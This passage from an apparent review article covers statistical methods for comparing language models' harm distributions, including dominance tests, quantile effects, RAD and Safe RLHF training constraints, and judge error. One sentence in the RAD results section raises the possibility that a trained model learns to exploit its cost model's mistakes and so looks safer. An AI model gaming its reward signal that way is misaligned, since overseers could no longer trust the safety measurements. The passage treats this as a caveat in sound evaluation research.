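where *Q*(*u*) is the *u* quantile and the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. The violation ratio for the claim that A is safer is *V*/(*V* + *W*). It is 0 if A dominates and 1 if B does.

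In Example 2, the two models score the same up to the 0.9 quantile. From there to the 0.975 quantile, A scores 1 and B scores 0, so *V* is 0.075 × 1 = 0.075. In the worst 2.5%, A scores 1 and B scores 4, so *W* is 0.025 × 3 = 0.075. The violation ratio is therefore 0.5.

The two areas are equal because *W* − *V* is always B's mean minus A's mean. A violation ratio below 0.5 therefore means only that A has the lower mean. Smaller ratios are more informative. Müller and Wiesel's results imply that if *V* is a quarter of *W* (a ratio of 0.2), A is preferable for everyone whose loss is never more than four times as steep in one part of the scale as in another. Someone who thinks the step from 3 to 4 is a hundred times as bad as the step from 0 to 1 could still prefer B.

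Many recent applications square each gap before adding them up, so that large gaps count more. In Example 2, the squared gaps are 0.075 × 1² = 0.075 where A is worse and 0.025 × 3² = 0.225 where A is better. The ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.25, a clear advantage for A. However, Müller and Wiesel point out that picking a winner whenever a squared-gap ratio is below a fixed limit can give inconsistent rankings. This can happen with the following three invented models, which all score 0 on 92% of cases.

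| Model | Scores on the other 8% of cases | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| K | 2 on 7%, 5 on 1% | 0.19 |
| L | 1 on 6%, 5 on 2% | 0.16 |
| M | 0 on 6%, 5 on 1%, 8 on 1% | 0.13 |

The squared-gap ratio is 0.40 for the claim that K is safer than L, 0.40 for the claim that L is safer than M, and 0.43 for the claim that M is safer than K. All three claims meet a limit of 0.45, so the ranking is circular. With plain gaps, any fixed limit below 0.5 gives a consistent ranking, though it may be incomplete.

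### Dominance rankings of language models

*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024; first version 2023) seems to be the first paper to use dominance tests to compare the risks of language models. Earlier researchers had used almost first-order dominance to compare the performance of neural networks.

To avoid choosing a limit, they average each model's squared-gap ratios against all its rivals and rank the models by that average. This prevents circular rankings, but the order of two models can depend on which others are in the test. Among the invented models, K has the lowest average ratio (0.49) and M has the highest (0.51), so K ranks first, but M would rank above K if L were removed.

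Nitsure and colleagues' second-order ratio compares running totals of the quantiles, added up from the worst cases, and it can depend on how many harmless cases the test contains. In Example 2 with A's mild failures raised to 11%, the second-order ratio for A is 0.32, so A looks safer. If the evaluator doubles the size of the test by adding prompts on which both models score 0, the ratio rises to just over 0.50 and B looks slightly safer. This happens because the difference in means leaves a gap between the two running totals that persists across all the harmless cases, so each extra one counts against A. The first-order ratio stays at 0.27.

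The researchers first tested how well twelve models followed instructions, using 5,000 prompts and eight automatic metrics that compare an answer with an expected one. They converted each metric's scores to percentiles among all the models' answers, then combined the percentiles into one score using a geometric mean. They compared the dominance rankings with the mean win rate, which public leaderboards often use. The win rate counts either how many rivals have a worse average or how often a model gives the best answer to a prompt. The last column of the table uses comparisons by ChatGPT instead of the automatic metrics.

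| Model | Rank by mean win rate | Rank by first-order test | Rank by second-order test | Second-order rank, ChatGPT as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alpaca | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| ChatGLM | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Flan-T5 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| StableLM | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| MPT-7B | 12 | 12 | 10 | 10 |

Flan-T5 ranked sixth by mean win rate but last by the second-order test because its worst answers were very bad, which a count of wins doesn't capture. Otherwise the two rankings were fairly similar, with the same four models in the top four places. They disagreed on 13 of the 66 pairs of models, and ten of those pairs included Flan-T5 or StableLM.

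Nitsure and colleagues argue that the dominance ranking is better because it agrees more closely with ChatGPT's judgements. But they turned those judgements into a ranking with the same second-order test, so part of the agreement may come from the shared method. The percentiles also discard information about severity, because the worst answer in the test gets roughly the same percentile whether it is slightly or vastly worse than the next one.

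The second experiment measured toxicity in five open models, three of them versions of Llama 2. Each model completed about 10,000 toxic and 10,000 non-toxic prompts, ten times per prompt. Perspective, an automated service, scored the completions on six measures, including insults and threats. The first- and second-order rankings were almost the same. The main results don't include a ranking by average toxicity, so they don't show whether the dominance tests revealed anything an average would have missed.

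When Perspective scored each prompt and completion together, Falcon 40B ranked last of five models on the toxic prompts and last on the non-toxic ones, but second on the two sets combined. This can't happen with exact dominance on a fixed scale, because if every other model dominated Falcon on both sets, they would also dominate it on the combined set. The reversal must come from the approximations in the ranking method or from a mistake in the tables.

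The statistical theory behind the rankings was also incomplete. The rankings used quantile gaps, but Nitsure and colleagues proved that the bootstrap works for ratios of gaps between distribution functions and left the proof for quantile gaps to future work. *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (Baíllo, Cárcamo and Mora-Corral, 2024) later gave conditions under which the bootstrap is reliable for a closely related measure, the smallest violation ratio at which almost dominance holds.

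### Dominance over several kinds of harm

Combining several metrics into one score hides how often the harms they measure occur together. Suppose two models each give toxic answers 10% of the time and false answers 10% of the time. One model's toxic answers are also its false ones, while the other model never gives an answer that is both. Testing toxicity and falsehood separately would show no difference between the models.

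A follow-up by several of the same researchers, *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024), addresses this by testing dominance on all metrics at once. Model A dominates model B if one can pair their answers so that, in every pair, A's answer is no worse than B's on any metric. With one metric, this means sorting both lists of scores and comparing them in order. With several, finding the best pairing is an optimal transport problem, the problem of turning one distribution into another with the least total effort.

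Estimating the ratio can take a lot of data. With *d* metrics, the error of the ordinary estimate generally shrinks in proportion to *n*<sup>−1/*d*</sup>, where *n* is the number of answers, so halving the error with eight metrics would take 256 times as many answers. Rioux and colleagues add a smoothing term that reduces this to about four times as many and speeds up the calculation, but the smoothed ratio only approximates the real one. The smoothed version would detect the difference between the two models above but would not rank either model ahead of the other.

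### Training a model against a dominance constraint

Developers could also use dominance as a goal in training. The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers with high rewards. A variant called Safe RLHF trains a separate cost model to score harm, then maximises the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit.

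Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replaced the limit on the average with a constraint on the whole distribution of costs. They call their method Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). It compares the model in training with a reference model, which is the version before reinforcement learning, and requires that

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big)_+\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

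*Q*<sub>ref</sub>(*q*) and *Q*<sub>new</sub>(*q*) are the *q*-quantiles of the two models' costs, *κ* is the required improvement, and *w*(*q*) sets how much each quantile counts. During training, the researchers estimate the quantiles from sampled answers and use a smoothed optimal transport calculation to find how changing each quantile would affect the total.

The weights connect RAD to a family of tail measures. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of all the quantiles,

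$$\rho_w(Z)=\int_0^1 w(q)\,Q_Z(q)\,dq$$

where the weights add up to 1 and never decrease towards the worse cases. Equal weights give the mean, and equal weights on the worst 10% with none elsewhere give the CVaR of the worst 10%. Other choices rise gradually. With the linear weights *w*(*q*) = 2*q*, the worst 5% of cases get about 10% of the weight, and model B in Example 2 is only slightly worse than model A (0.198 against 0.190). If A dominates B at second order, every spectral risk measure is at least as low for A.

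### A policy can satisfy the constraint and have a worse tail

RAD's constraint counts the quantiles at which the new model is better and ignores those at which it is worse. The difference between the models' risks includes both:

$$\rho_w(\text{ref})-\rho_w(\text{new})=\underbrace{\int_0^1 w\,(Q_{\text{ref}}-Q_{\text{new}})_+\,dq}_{\text{improvements}}-\underbrace{\int_0^1 w\,(Q_{\text{new}}-Q_{\text{ref}})_+\,dq}_{\text{reverse violations}}$$

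Suppose the reference model has a cost of 1 on 20% of answers, the new model has a cost of 50 on 1%, and all other answers have a cost of 0. With equal weights, the improvements total 0.19, so the new model satisfies the constraint if *κ* is 0.15, even though the reverse violations total 0.49. The average cost rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the worst cost from 1 to 50.

Putting all the weight on the worst 10% doesn't prevent this. The improvements between the 0.90 and 0.99 quantiles would total 0.9, enough to satisfy the same constraint, even though the CVaR would rise from 1 to 5.

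With equal weights, the constraint is looser than the corresponding limit in Safe RLHF. Any model that lowers the average cost by *κ* must have improvements of at least *κ*, but a model with improvements of at least *κ* may not lower the average cost by *κ*. A limit on the average cost would have ruled out the new model in the example.

Chittepu and colleagues write that the constraint guarantees a lower spectral risk "provided reverse violations vanish", and that in practice these violations shrink during training and typically approach zero. However, they report only the improvements minus the reverse violations, so readers can't check how much of the tail became worse.

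The training method offers some protection because it gives each answer a bonus that depends on how many of the improved quantiles are at or above the answer's cost. Very harmful answers get little or no bonus, so the model learns to avoid them. But once an answer is worse than all the improved quantiles, making it worse doesn't reduce the bonus further, apart from a small effect of the smoothing. In Safe RLHF, the penalty keeps growing with the cost. A direct remedy would be a second constraint that caps the reverse violations, with extra weight on the highest quantiles.

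### RAD's results against Safe RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with seven weightings and three random seeds each. They set equivalent targets for RAD and Safe RLHF and used the same reward and cost models for both. They also used the cost model to classify answers as safe or unsafe. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful prompts, they used GPT-4o-mini to compare each RAD model's answers with Safe RLHF's and pick the less harmful answer or record a tie.

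| RAD weighting | Safe answers | HarmBench, RAD less harmful | HarmBench, RAD more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Near the 0.9 quantile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| Worst 10% (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| Power | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

Safe RLHF gave safe answers 93% of the time, compared with 55% for the reference model. The paper states that RAD models consistently beat both, but two of the seven RAD models did worse than Safe RLHF. Those two also varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 5 and 10 percentage points. The power and exponential weightings, which rise gradually towards the worst cases, had the clearest advantage on HarmBench. The reward model scored them about as helpful as Safe RLHF, and the CVaR version as less helpful.

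These results are only indirect evidence about the tail. Counts of safe answers and pairwise wins don't measure how bad the worst answers are. The reductions in tail risk were measured with the same cost model that guided training, so a model that had learned to exploit the cost model's mistakes would also look safer. RAD and Safe RLHF also used different reinforcement learning algorithms, which could explain part of the difference.

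The CVaR version had a lower tail risk than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost. A model that dominates another at either order can't have a higher average cost or a higher tail risk, so on these average results neither model dominates the other. The choice between them depends on how much more the worst 10% of answers matter than the rest.

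## Quantile effects: locating where two models or groups differ

When neither of two models dominates the other, an evaluator usually wants to know where in the distribution each one does better, and by how much. Quantile effects measure this by comparing the models at the same position in their distributions, such as median with median. For models A and B, the quantile effect at level *u* is

$$\Delta(u)=Q_B(u)-Q_A(u)$$

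where *Q*(*u*) is the *u* quantile of a model's harm scores. A positive value means that B's score is worse at that level. In Example 2, the effect changes sign near the top.

| Level | Quantile, A | Quantile, B | Quantile effect, B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 to 0.975 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Above 0.975 | 1 | 4 | +3 |

Averaging the quantile effects over all levels gives 0.075 × (−1) + 0.025 × 3 = 0, the difference between the means. The two are always equal because a mean is the average of all the quantiles. Averaging over the worst 5% gives +1, the difference between the CVaRs of 2 and 1. *QuEst* (Deng, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) also averages quantiles over ranges below the tail. An evaluator who finds single quantiles too noisy could average effects over ranges in the same way, reporting −1 for levels 0.90 to 0.95 and +1 for 0.95 to 1.

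If A dominates B at first order, the quantile effect is never negative. Exact dominance is often too much to expect from real models. When Nitsure and colleagues plotted the quantiles of language models, they found no clear order among the curves.

Doksum (1974), in *Empirical Probability Plots and Statistical Inference for Nonlinear Models*, compared distributions that aren't just shifted copies of each other. The paper shows that, for two continuous variables *X* and *Y*, essentially only one function of *X* can be added to *X* to produce the distribution of *Y*. At the *u* quantile of *X*, this function equals the quantile effect.

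### Estimating effects at every level

With equal numbers of answers from two models, an evaluator can estimate the quantile effects by sorting both lists of scores and subtracting them rank by rank. Testing each level separately would make false alarms likely, since there are so many levels. Chernozhukov, Fernandez-Val and colleagues (2016), in *Generic Inference on Quantile and Quantile Effect Functions for Discrete Outcomes*, give a method for a band that covers the true effects at all levels at once with 95% probability in large samples. Applied to two models, it works as follows:

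1. Resample the prompts about 1,000 times, keeping both models' answers to a prompt together, and recalculate both distribution functions each time.
2. Estimate a standard error for each distribution function at each score from the spread of the resampled values.
3. For each resample, find the largest deviation from the original estimates, in standard errors, over all scores and both models. The 0.95 quantile of these deviations sets the width of a band around each distribution function.
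4. Read each band sideways to get a band for the model's quantiles.
5. Subtract one quantile band from the other. The upper limit for the effect is B's highest plausible quantile minus A's lowest, and the lower limit is the reverse.

For the sample from Example 2 in the previous section, with 100 mild failures from A and 25 severe ones from B in 1,000 answers each, the band is roughly:

| Level | 95% band, B minus A |
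|---|---|
| Up to 0.879 | 0 |
| 0.879 to 0.921 | −1 to 0 |
| 0.921 to 0.964 | −1 |
| 0.964 to 0.986 | −1 to +3 |
| Above 0.986 | +3 |

The band is entirely below zero over one range of quantile levels and entirely above zero over another, so it rules out dominance by either distribution, as the bootstrap test did. If the band had included zero at every level, the data would have been compatible with identical distributions.

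The band is too narrow at the very top because resampling can't produce a severe failure from A if the sample contains none. The method therefore treats A's rate of severe failures as zero, though the true rate could be as high as 0.3%.

Covering all levels at once makes the results moderately less precise. Hirata, Byambadalai and colleagues (2026) compared distribution functions in simulations and found that bands covering all the tested scores were 26% to 32% wider than separate intervals (*Efficient Inference for Distributional Treatment Effects with Partially Observed Outcomes*).

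### Coarse scores and ties

Many judges use only a few grades, so most answers are tied. A tiny change in a failure rate can then move a quantile by a whole grade. For example, the 0.95 quantile is a severe score if 5.1% of answers are severe, but not if 4.9% are. The usual formulas for a quantile's uncertainty fail with ties like these. Some researchers break the ties by adding random noise to the scores, but Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that this changes the quantity being estimated. Their method works with ties because it starts with distribution functions, which change smoothly as the share of answers at each grade changes.

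Checking only a few quantiles is also risky when scores are coarse. In OpenAI's controlled comparison of safety training, human reviewers rated 13% of one model's answers unsafe and 10% of the other's. The boundary between safe and unsafe ratings therefore falls at the 0.87 quantile for the first model and the 0.90 quantile for the second. An evaluator who checked only the median and the 0.75 quantile would miss this difference.

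Comparing failure rates at every threshold is often simpler than comparing quantiles. Hirata and colleagues give an example in which an update leaves the median quality rating at 3 but cuts the failure rate at the lowest threshold (the share of answers rated 1 or lower) from 20% to 10%. Differences in failure rates also don't depend on the distances between grades, whereas a quantile effect of +3 is meaningful only if those distances are meaningful.

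The same paper compares two open models, Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B, on 695 prompts. The researchers randomly picked one model's answer to each prompt. They used human ratings from 1 to 5 for only 200 of these answers, and used GPT-4 Turbo's scores to help estimate the human ratings of the rest.

| Human rating | Change in share, Mixtral minus Mistral | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.5 points | 4.2 |
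| 2 or lower | +1.2 points | 5.5 |
| 3 or lower | −5.8 points | 6.6 |
| 4 or lower | −5.2 points | 6.8 |

The results are compatible with no difference, because every estimated difference is smaller than its standard error. In the point estimates, Mixtral gives more very poor answers and also more excellent ones, but two hundred ratings are too few to locate differences of this size.

### Quantile regression

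Comparing groups of users is harder than comparing models on the same prompts because the groups may send different requests. Quantile regression, which Bassett and Koenker introduced in *Regression Quantiles* (1978), estimates how a quantile depends on known features of a request or user, such as topic and language.

The method builds on the fact that a sample quantile minimises a lopsided penalty. For harm scores *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>*n*</sub>, the *u* quantile is the value of *q* that minimises

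$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_u(s_i-q),\qquad \rho_u(r)=\begin{cases}u\,r & r\ge 0\\ (u-1)\,r & r<0\end{cases}$$

At the 0.95 level, the penalty per point is 19 times as large for scores above *q* as for scores below it, so the *q* with the smallest total penalty has about 5% of the scores above it. Bassett and Koenker replaced the single number *q* with a linear function of the features. For example, the coefficient for Bengali at the 0.95 level would estimate how much the 0.95 quantile of harm differs between Bengali and English requests on the same topic.

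A linear formula fits poorly when scores take only a few values. Chernozhukov and colleagues instead fit a separate yes-or-no regression at each threshold, a method called distribution regression. They applied it to the number of doctor visits in a health insurance experiment in Oregon. Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, underestimated both the share of people with no visits and the share with many. With distribution regression, they found that insurance raised the number of visits, especially among the heaviest users. Harm scores often have a similar distribution, with many zeros and a few high values.

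### Effects within a group and effects overall

A quantile regression coefficient describes the effect among requests with the same features, which can differ greatly from the effect on the overall distribution. For example, an update might improve answers to the 90% of requests that are ordinary but not to the 10% that are risky.

| Requests | Old model's scores | Updated model's scores | Effect at the 0.95 quantile |
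|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 on 90%, 2 on 10% | 0 on 96%, 2 on 4% | −2 |
| Risky | 0 on 20%, 8 on 80% | 0 on 20%, 8 on 80% | 0 |
| All | 0 on 83%, 2 on 9%, 8 on 8% | 0 on 88.4%, 2 on 3.6%, 8 on 8% | 0 |

The worst 5% of ordinary requests improve, but the worst 5% of all requests are risky ones, which don't improve. The improvement appears lower in the overall distribution, between the 0.83 and 0.884 quantiles. The weighted average of the two within-group effects is −1.8, which differs from the overall effect at the 0.95 quantile. If the effects were differences in means, their weighted average would equal the overall effect.

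To get the overall effect, an evaluator has to average the distribution functions instead of the quantiles:

$$F(t)=\sum_x w(x)\,F(t\mid x)$$

Here *w*(*x*) is the share of requests with features *x*. The evaluator then computes the quantiles from *F*. Using the same shares for two groups of users removes the part of the gap that comes from differences in their requests, as it did for refusal rates. Hirata and colleagues note that Firpo (2007) showed how to estimate overall quantile effects efficiently.

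Chernozhukov and colleagues used this kind of averaging to study the gap between Black and white children's test scores in the United States. They found a very small gap at eight months and a large one at seven years, particularly among high scores. Differences in measured socio-economic factors explained most of the increase.

### Quantile effects in a recent safety study

Few evaluations of AI models from 2025 and 2026 report quantile effects, and quantile regression seems to be even rarer. Deng and colleagues come close by estimating the average toxicity of the worst 25% of answers from each of eight models, but this gives only one number per model.

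In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) publish enough quantiles for readers to calculate the effects themselves. They trained Qwen-3.5-4B on 5,000 examples of safe answers and tested it on 700 harmful prompts. A classifier estimated the probability that each answer was harmful, and answers above 0.4 counted as failures. The failure rate fell from 43% to 35%. They then fine-tuned the safer model on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful and half from a film-review classification task, which raised the failure rate to 55%.

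| Quantile | Before safety training | After safety training | Effect of safety training | Effect of harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.161 | 0.094 | −0.067 | +0.025 |
| 0.25 | 0.248 | 0.164 | −0.084 | +0.063 |
| 0.50 | 0.365 | 0.296 | −0.069 | +0.150 |
| 0.75 | 0.531 | 0.504 | −0.027 | +0.201 |
| 0.90 | 0.707 | 0.738 | +0.031 | +0.152 |
| 0.95 | 0.824 | 0.867 | +0.043 | +0.080 |
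| 0.99 | 0.938 | 0.961 | +0.023 | +0.031 |

Safety training lowered the scores of most answers but raised the highest ones. Interpolating between the published quantiles suggests that the curves for before and after training cross at a score of about 0.6. With a threshold above that score, the model would have looked safer before safety training than after it.

The evidence that the tail got worse is weak. Entesari and Fazlyab give no error bars for these two versions of the model. If the two sets of answers are independent, the spacing of the quantiles implies a standard error of about 0.03 for the effects at the 0.90 and 0.95 quantiles, so the increases there could be due to chance. The improvement at the median is about four standard errors. The scores also measure the classifier's confidence that an answer is harmful, which may have little to do with how severe the harm would be.

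Harmful fine-tuning raised all seven quantiles, the 0.75 quantile most. The score at the 0.99 quantile was already 0.961 and can't exceed 1, so the small effect there doesn't show that the worst answers were barely affected.

### A quantile effect is not the effect on a prompt

Suppose a model always fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts, and its update always fails on 20 different ones. Both versions have the same distribution of scores, so every quantile effect is zero. But the update has fixed 20 failures and introduced 20 new ones.

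A quantile effect compares whichever prompts have the same rank for each model. It equals the effect on individual prompts only under rank invariance, the assumption that every prompt keeps its rank. In Example 2, if B's severe failures all occur on prompts where A fails mildly, B scores 3 points worse than A on 2.5% of prompts and 1 point better on 7.5%, which matches the quantile effects. If the two models fail on entirely different prompts, B scores 4 points worse on 2.5% and 1 point better on 10%. The quantile effects are the same in both cases, but in the second case B is not 3 points worse on any prompt.

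Dominance also doesn't guarantee that every prompt is at least as safe as before. An update that always fails on 15 prompts dominates a model that always fails on 20, even if the old model handled all 15 safely. The two totals alone are consistent with anywhere from 5 to 35 prompts having changed.

### Comparing two models prompt by prompt

Most social experiments can't resolve this uncertainty, because each person either gets the treatment or doesn't. But evaluators can give both AI models the same prompt. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about simulated survey respondents, who can answer the same question under every condition.

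With one answer per prompt, however, some changes are due only to chance. The table compares an old model and its update in three situations where both versions fail 2% of the time.

| Failure pattern on 1,000 prompts | Both fail | Newly broken | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same 20 prompts | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 20 prompts, all different after the update | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| A 2% chance on every prompt, before and after | 0.4 | 19.6 | 19.6 |

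The last row gives expected numbers for an update that changed nothing. About 39 prompts seem to change outcome, almost as many as when the failures really moved. As in Example 1, repeating the prompts distinguishes the two cases. If every prompt has a 2% chance of failing and is answered five times, only about four of the 1,000 prompts will fail more than once. Running the old model twice also shows how many changes to expect from chance alone.

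Pairing can also make comparisons of failure rates more precise. Suppose the old model fails on 20 prompts and the update fails on only 10 of those. If the evaluator treats the results as two separate samples, the *p*-value is about 0.07. If the evaluator compares them prompt by prompt, 10 improved and none got worse, which gives a *p*-value of 0.002. If the update's 10 failures were instead on prompts the old model passed, 20 would have improved and 10 got worse, and the paired *p*-value would be about 0.10. For tests of models compressed to 4 bits per weight, *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) proposes deciding in advance the smallest paired difference a benchmark should be able to detect.

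Many safety studies already have the data for paired comparisons. Abhishek and colleagues ran paired tests on eleven models that answered the same prompts, and Yuan and colleagues showed human reviewers the models' answers to each prompt side by side.

A good report would give the overall effects and also say how many prompts improved and how many got worse. The overall effects can be reported as quantile effects with an uncertainty band or as differences in failure rates at each threshold. They are the right guide for someone who will send new prompts of the same kind. The prompt-by-prompt changes matter more to a company that sends the same few prompts every day, or to a developer whose filter blocks the old model's known failures. If 20 prompts stop failing and 20 others start, that filter could miss all the new failures.

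### Limiting new failures during training

Entesari and Fazlyab build a prompt-by-prompt comparison into training. For each of *n* safety examples, they measure the loss *ℓ*<sub>*i*</sub>, which is higher when the model is less likely to give a chosen safe answer. They then fine-tune the model on a new task while requiring that

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{\ell_i^{\text{new}}-\ell_i^{\text{old}}>\tau\}\le\alpha$$

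The main experiments set *τ* to 0.1 and *α* to 5%, which allows the safe answer to become more than about 10% less likely on at most 5% of the examples. To make the count of such examples usable in training, the researchers replace it with a smoother function that is never smaller than the count.

RAD's constraint, described in the previous section, compares quantiles, so it can't detect failures that move from one prompt to another. The constraint discussed here can, because it limits how many individual examples may get worse by more than *τ*. However, 20 newly broken prompts out of 1,000 are only 2% and would be within the limit, and the constraint doesn't restrict how much worse those prompts may get.

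When the researchers repeated the harmful fine-tuning with this constraint, the average failure rate over three training runs was 34%, compared with 55% without it. All seven quantiles were slightly lower than before the fine-tuning, by 0.005 to 0.040, though the differences at the 0.10, 0.75 and 0.90 levels were no larger than the standard deviation between runs. The quantiles don't show how many of the 700 test prompts got worse. We can't infer that number from the constraint either, because it applies to the training examples and holds only approximately when the model learns from small batches.

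## Sampling error and judge error in the worst cases

Quantiles, tail averages and worst-group rates depend on few cases, so chance and mistakes by the judge affect them more than they affect a mean. In a test of 1,000 prompts, one misjudged answer can shift the average of the worst 1% up to a hundred times as much as it shifts the overall average.

### What a test with no failures can rule out

Suppose a model gives 1,000 independent answers and none of them is unsafe. If its true failure rate is *R*, the chance of this result is (1 − *R*)<sup>1000</sup>, which falls to 5% when *R* is about 0.3%. The data are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with any failure rate up to 0.3%. For *n* answers, the upper limit is

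$$R_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, an evaluator would need about three million answers without a failure to show that a failure rate is below one in a million.

Repeated answers to the same prompt may not count as independent trials. Suppose the evaluator sends each of 100 prompts ten times and sees no failures. If failures are spread evenly, as in model A of Example 1, the limit is still 0.3%. If each prompt either always fails or never does, as in model B, ten answers are no more informative than one, and the limit is 3%. A test with no failures can't show which pattern applies, so 3% is the safer figure.

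The rule also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only three quarters of them, the limit for 1,000 answers rises from 0.3% to 0.4%.

### How precise a tail average is

The worst 5% of the 901 prompts in *SHARP* is only about 45 prompts. The standard error of a CVaR estimate is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{tail}}^2+\alpha\,(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha-\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)^2}{n(1-\alpha)}}$$

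where *σ*<sub>tail</sub> is the standard deviation of the scores in the tail and *n*(1 − *α*) is the number of cases there. For example, suppose harm scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.

| Measure, 901 prompts | Cases in the average | True value | Standard error | Error as a share of the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 901 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 3% |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 45 | 4.0 | 0.21 | 5% |
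| CVaR, worst 1% | 9 | 5.6 | 0.47 | 8% |

The errors are larger if the tail is heavier, and the formula itself is unreliable with only nine cases.

Abhishek and colleagues recommend sorting models into risk tiers instead of ranking them, because the intervals for some neighbouring models overlap. They suggest users may treat models in the same tier as interchangeable if nothing else separates them. But overlapping intervals show only that the test couldn't separate the models. With a small enough test, all eleven would be in one tier. An interval for the difference between two models is a better guide to whether they differ, especially when both answered the same prompts.

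Random errors in the scores also push a tail average upward, because the worst 5% includes many answers that the judge scored too harshly. Suppose every answer is equally harmful and the judge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a point. The average of the worst 5% will be about one point too high, although the mean will be about right. A larger test doesn't remove this bias. If the judge is noisier on one model's answers than on another's, the first model will seem to have a worse tail.

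### False alarms across many groups

Suppose an evaluator compares 20 groups of users with the overall average and tests each at the 5% level. If the model treats all the groups alike and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each group's *p*-value must be below 0.0025 to count as significant. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but makes real problems harder to find. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a given difference, the evaluator needs about 1.9 times as many answers per group.

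The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups, instead of the chance of having any. The evaluator sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *i* for which

$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{i}{m}\times 0.05$$

and flags the first *i* groups. Suppose the five smallest of 20 *p*-values are 0.0004, 0.003, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.04, and the rest are above 0.05. Without a correction, the evaluator would flag five groups. Benjamini–Hochberg flags four and Bonferroni only one.

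A correction covers only the tests the evaluator chooses to include. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which studies how web search and other conditions affect models' answers, applies Benjamini–Hochberg to its primary tests. It treats others, including separate analyses of two benchmarks, as exploratory and reports their uncorrected *p*-values. This is reasonable if readers know which tests are exploratory, but an evaluator could avoid the correction by calling every comparison between groups exploratory.

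In safety testing, missing a badly served group may be much worse than a false alarm. The evaluator could therefore flag groups at the uncorrected 5% level, then retest only those groups with new answers. A false alarm remains only if it occurs in both tests, which happens for at most 0.25% of groups, the same limit as with Bonferroni. A real problem must also appear in both tests, so the second test should be large.

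### Partial pooling

Pulling small groups' estimates towards the overall average, as described earlier for refusal rates, is known as partial pooling. In a common version, the groups' true failure rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*. If group *g* has *x*<sub>*g*</sub> failures in *n*<sub>*g*</sub> answers, its pooled estimate is

$$\hat p_g=\frac{x_g+a}{n_g+a+b}$$

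The adjustment is equivalent to adding *a* + *b* answers to every group, *a* of them failures. The evaluator estimates *a* and *b* from all the groups, and *a* + *b* is larger when the groups' failure rates are more alike. The table shows two groups with the same observed failure rate when the overall rate is 2%.

| Failures | Observed rate | Pooled, groups much alike (*a* + *b* = 200) | Pooled, groups very different (*a* + *b* = 20) |
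|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 50 | 10% | 3.6% | 7.7% |
| 200 of 2,000 | 10% | 9.3% | 9.9% |

Publishing the observed counts next to the pooled estimates lets readers see when pooling has hidden a possible problem in a small group.

The same method works for prompts. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) combines several beta distributions, which together can describe a test where most prompts almost never fail and a few fail often. Its estimates from five answers per task closely follow those from 80. The method also compares prompt templates to estimate how much a model's performance depends on them.

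Five answers per prompt can't fully determine what would happen in 80, however many prompts are tested. Many different distributions of *p* predict the same results for five answers but different results for 80, so the forecast for 80 depends on the shape assumed for the distribution. The risk of error is greatest for failures too rare to appear in the first five answers.

### Judge errors when failures are rare

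An automated judge can be very accurate and still be wrong about most of the answers it flags. Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers, of which 100 (0.1%) are harmful, and the judge catches every harmful answer but wrongly flags 0.5% of the safe ones. The judge would then flag about 600 answers, and about 500 of them would be safe.

| | Answers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 100 |
| Safe | 99,900 | about 500 |
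| Total | 100,000 | about 600 |

About five in six flags are false, so the measured failure rate is 0.6% when the true rate is 0.1%. False flags also make models look more alike. A second model with three times as many harmful answers would have a measured rate of 0.8%, only a third higher.

In general, if a share *π* of answers is harmful, and the judge flags a share *s* of harmful answers and a share *f* of safe ones, the share of flags that are correct is

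$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

An evaluator who knew *s* and *f* exactly could correct the measured rate, but estimating *f* precisely takes a lot of human work. If people check 200 safe answers and find the judge wrongly flagged one, the 95% confidence interval for *f* runs from about 0.01% to 2.8%. Having people check the 600 flagged answers is more efficient.

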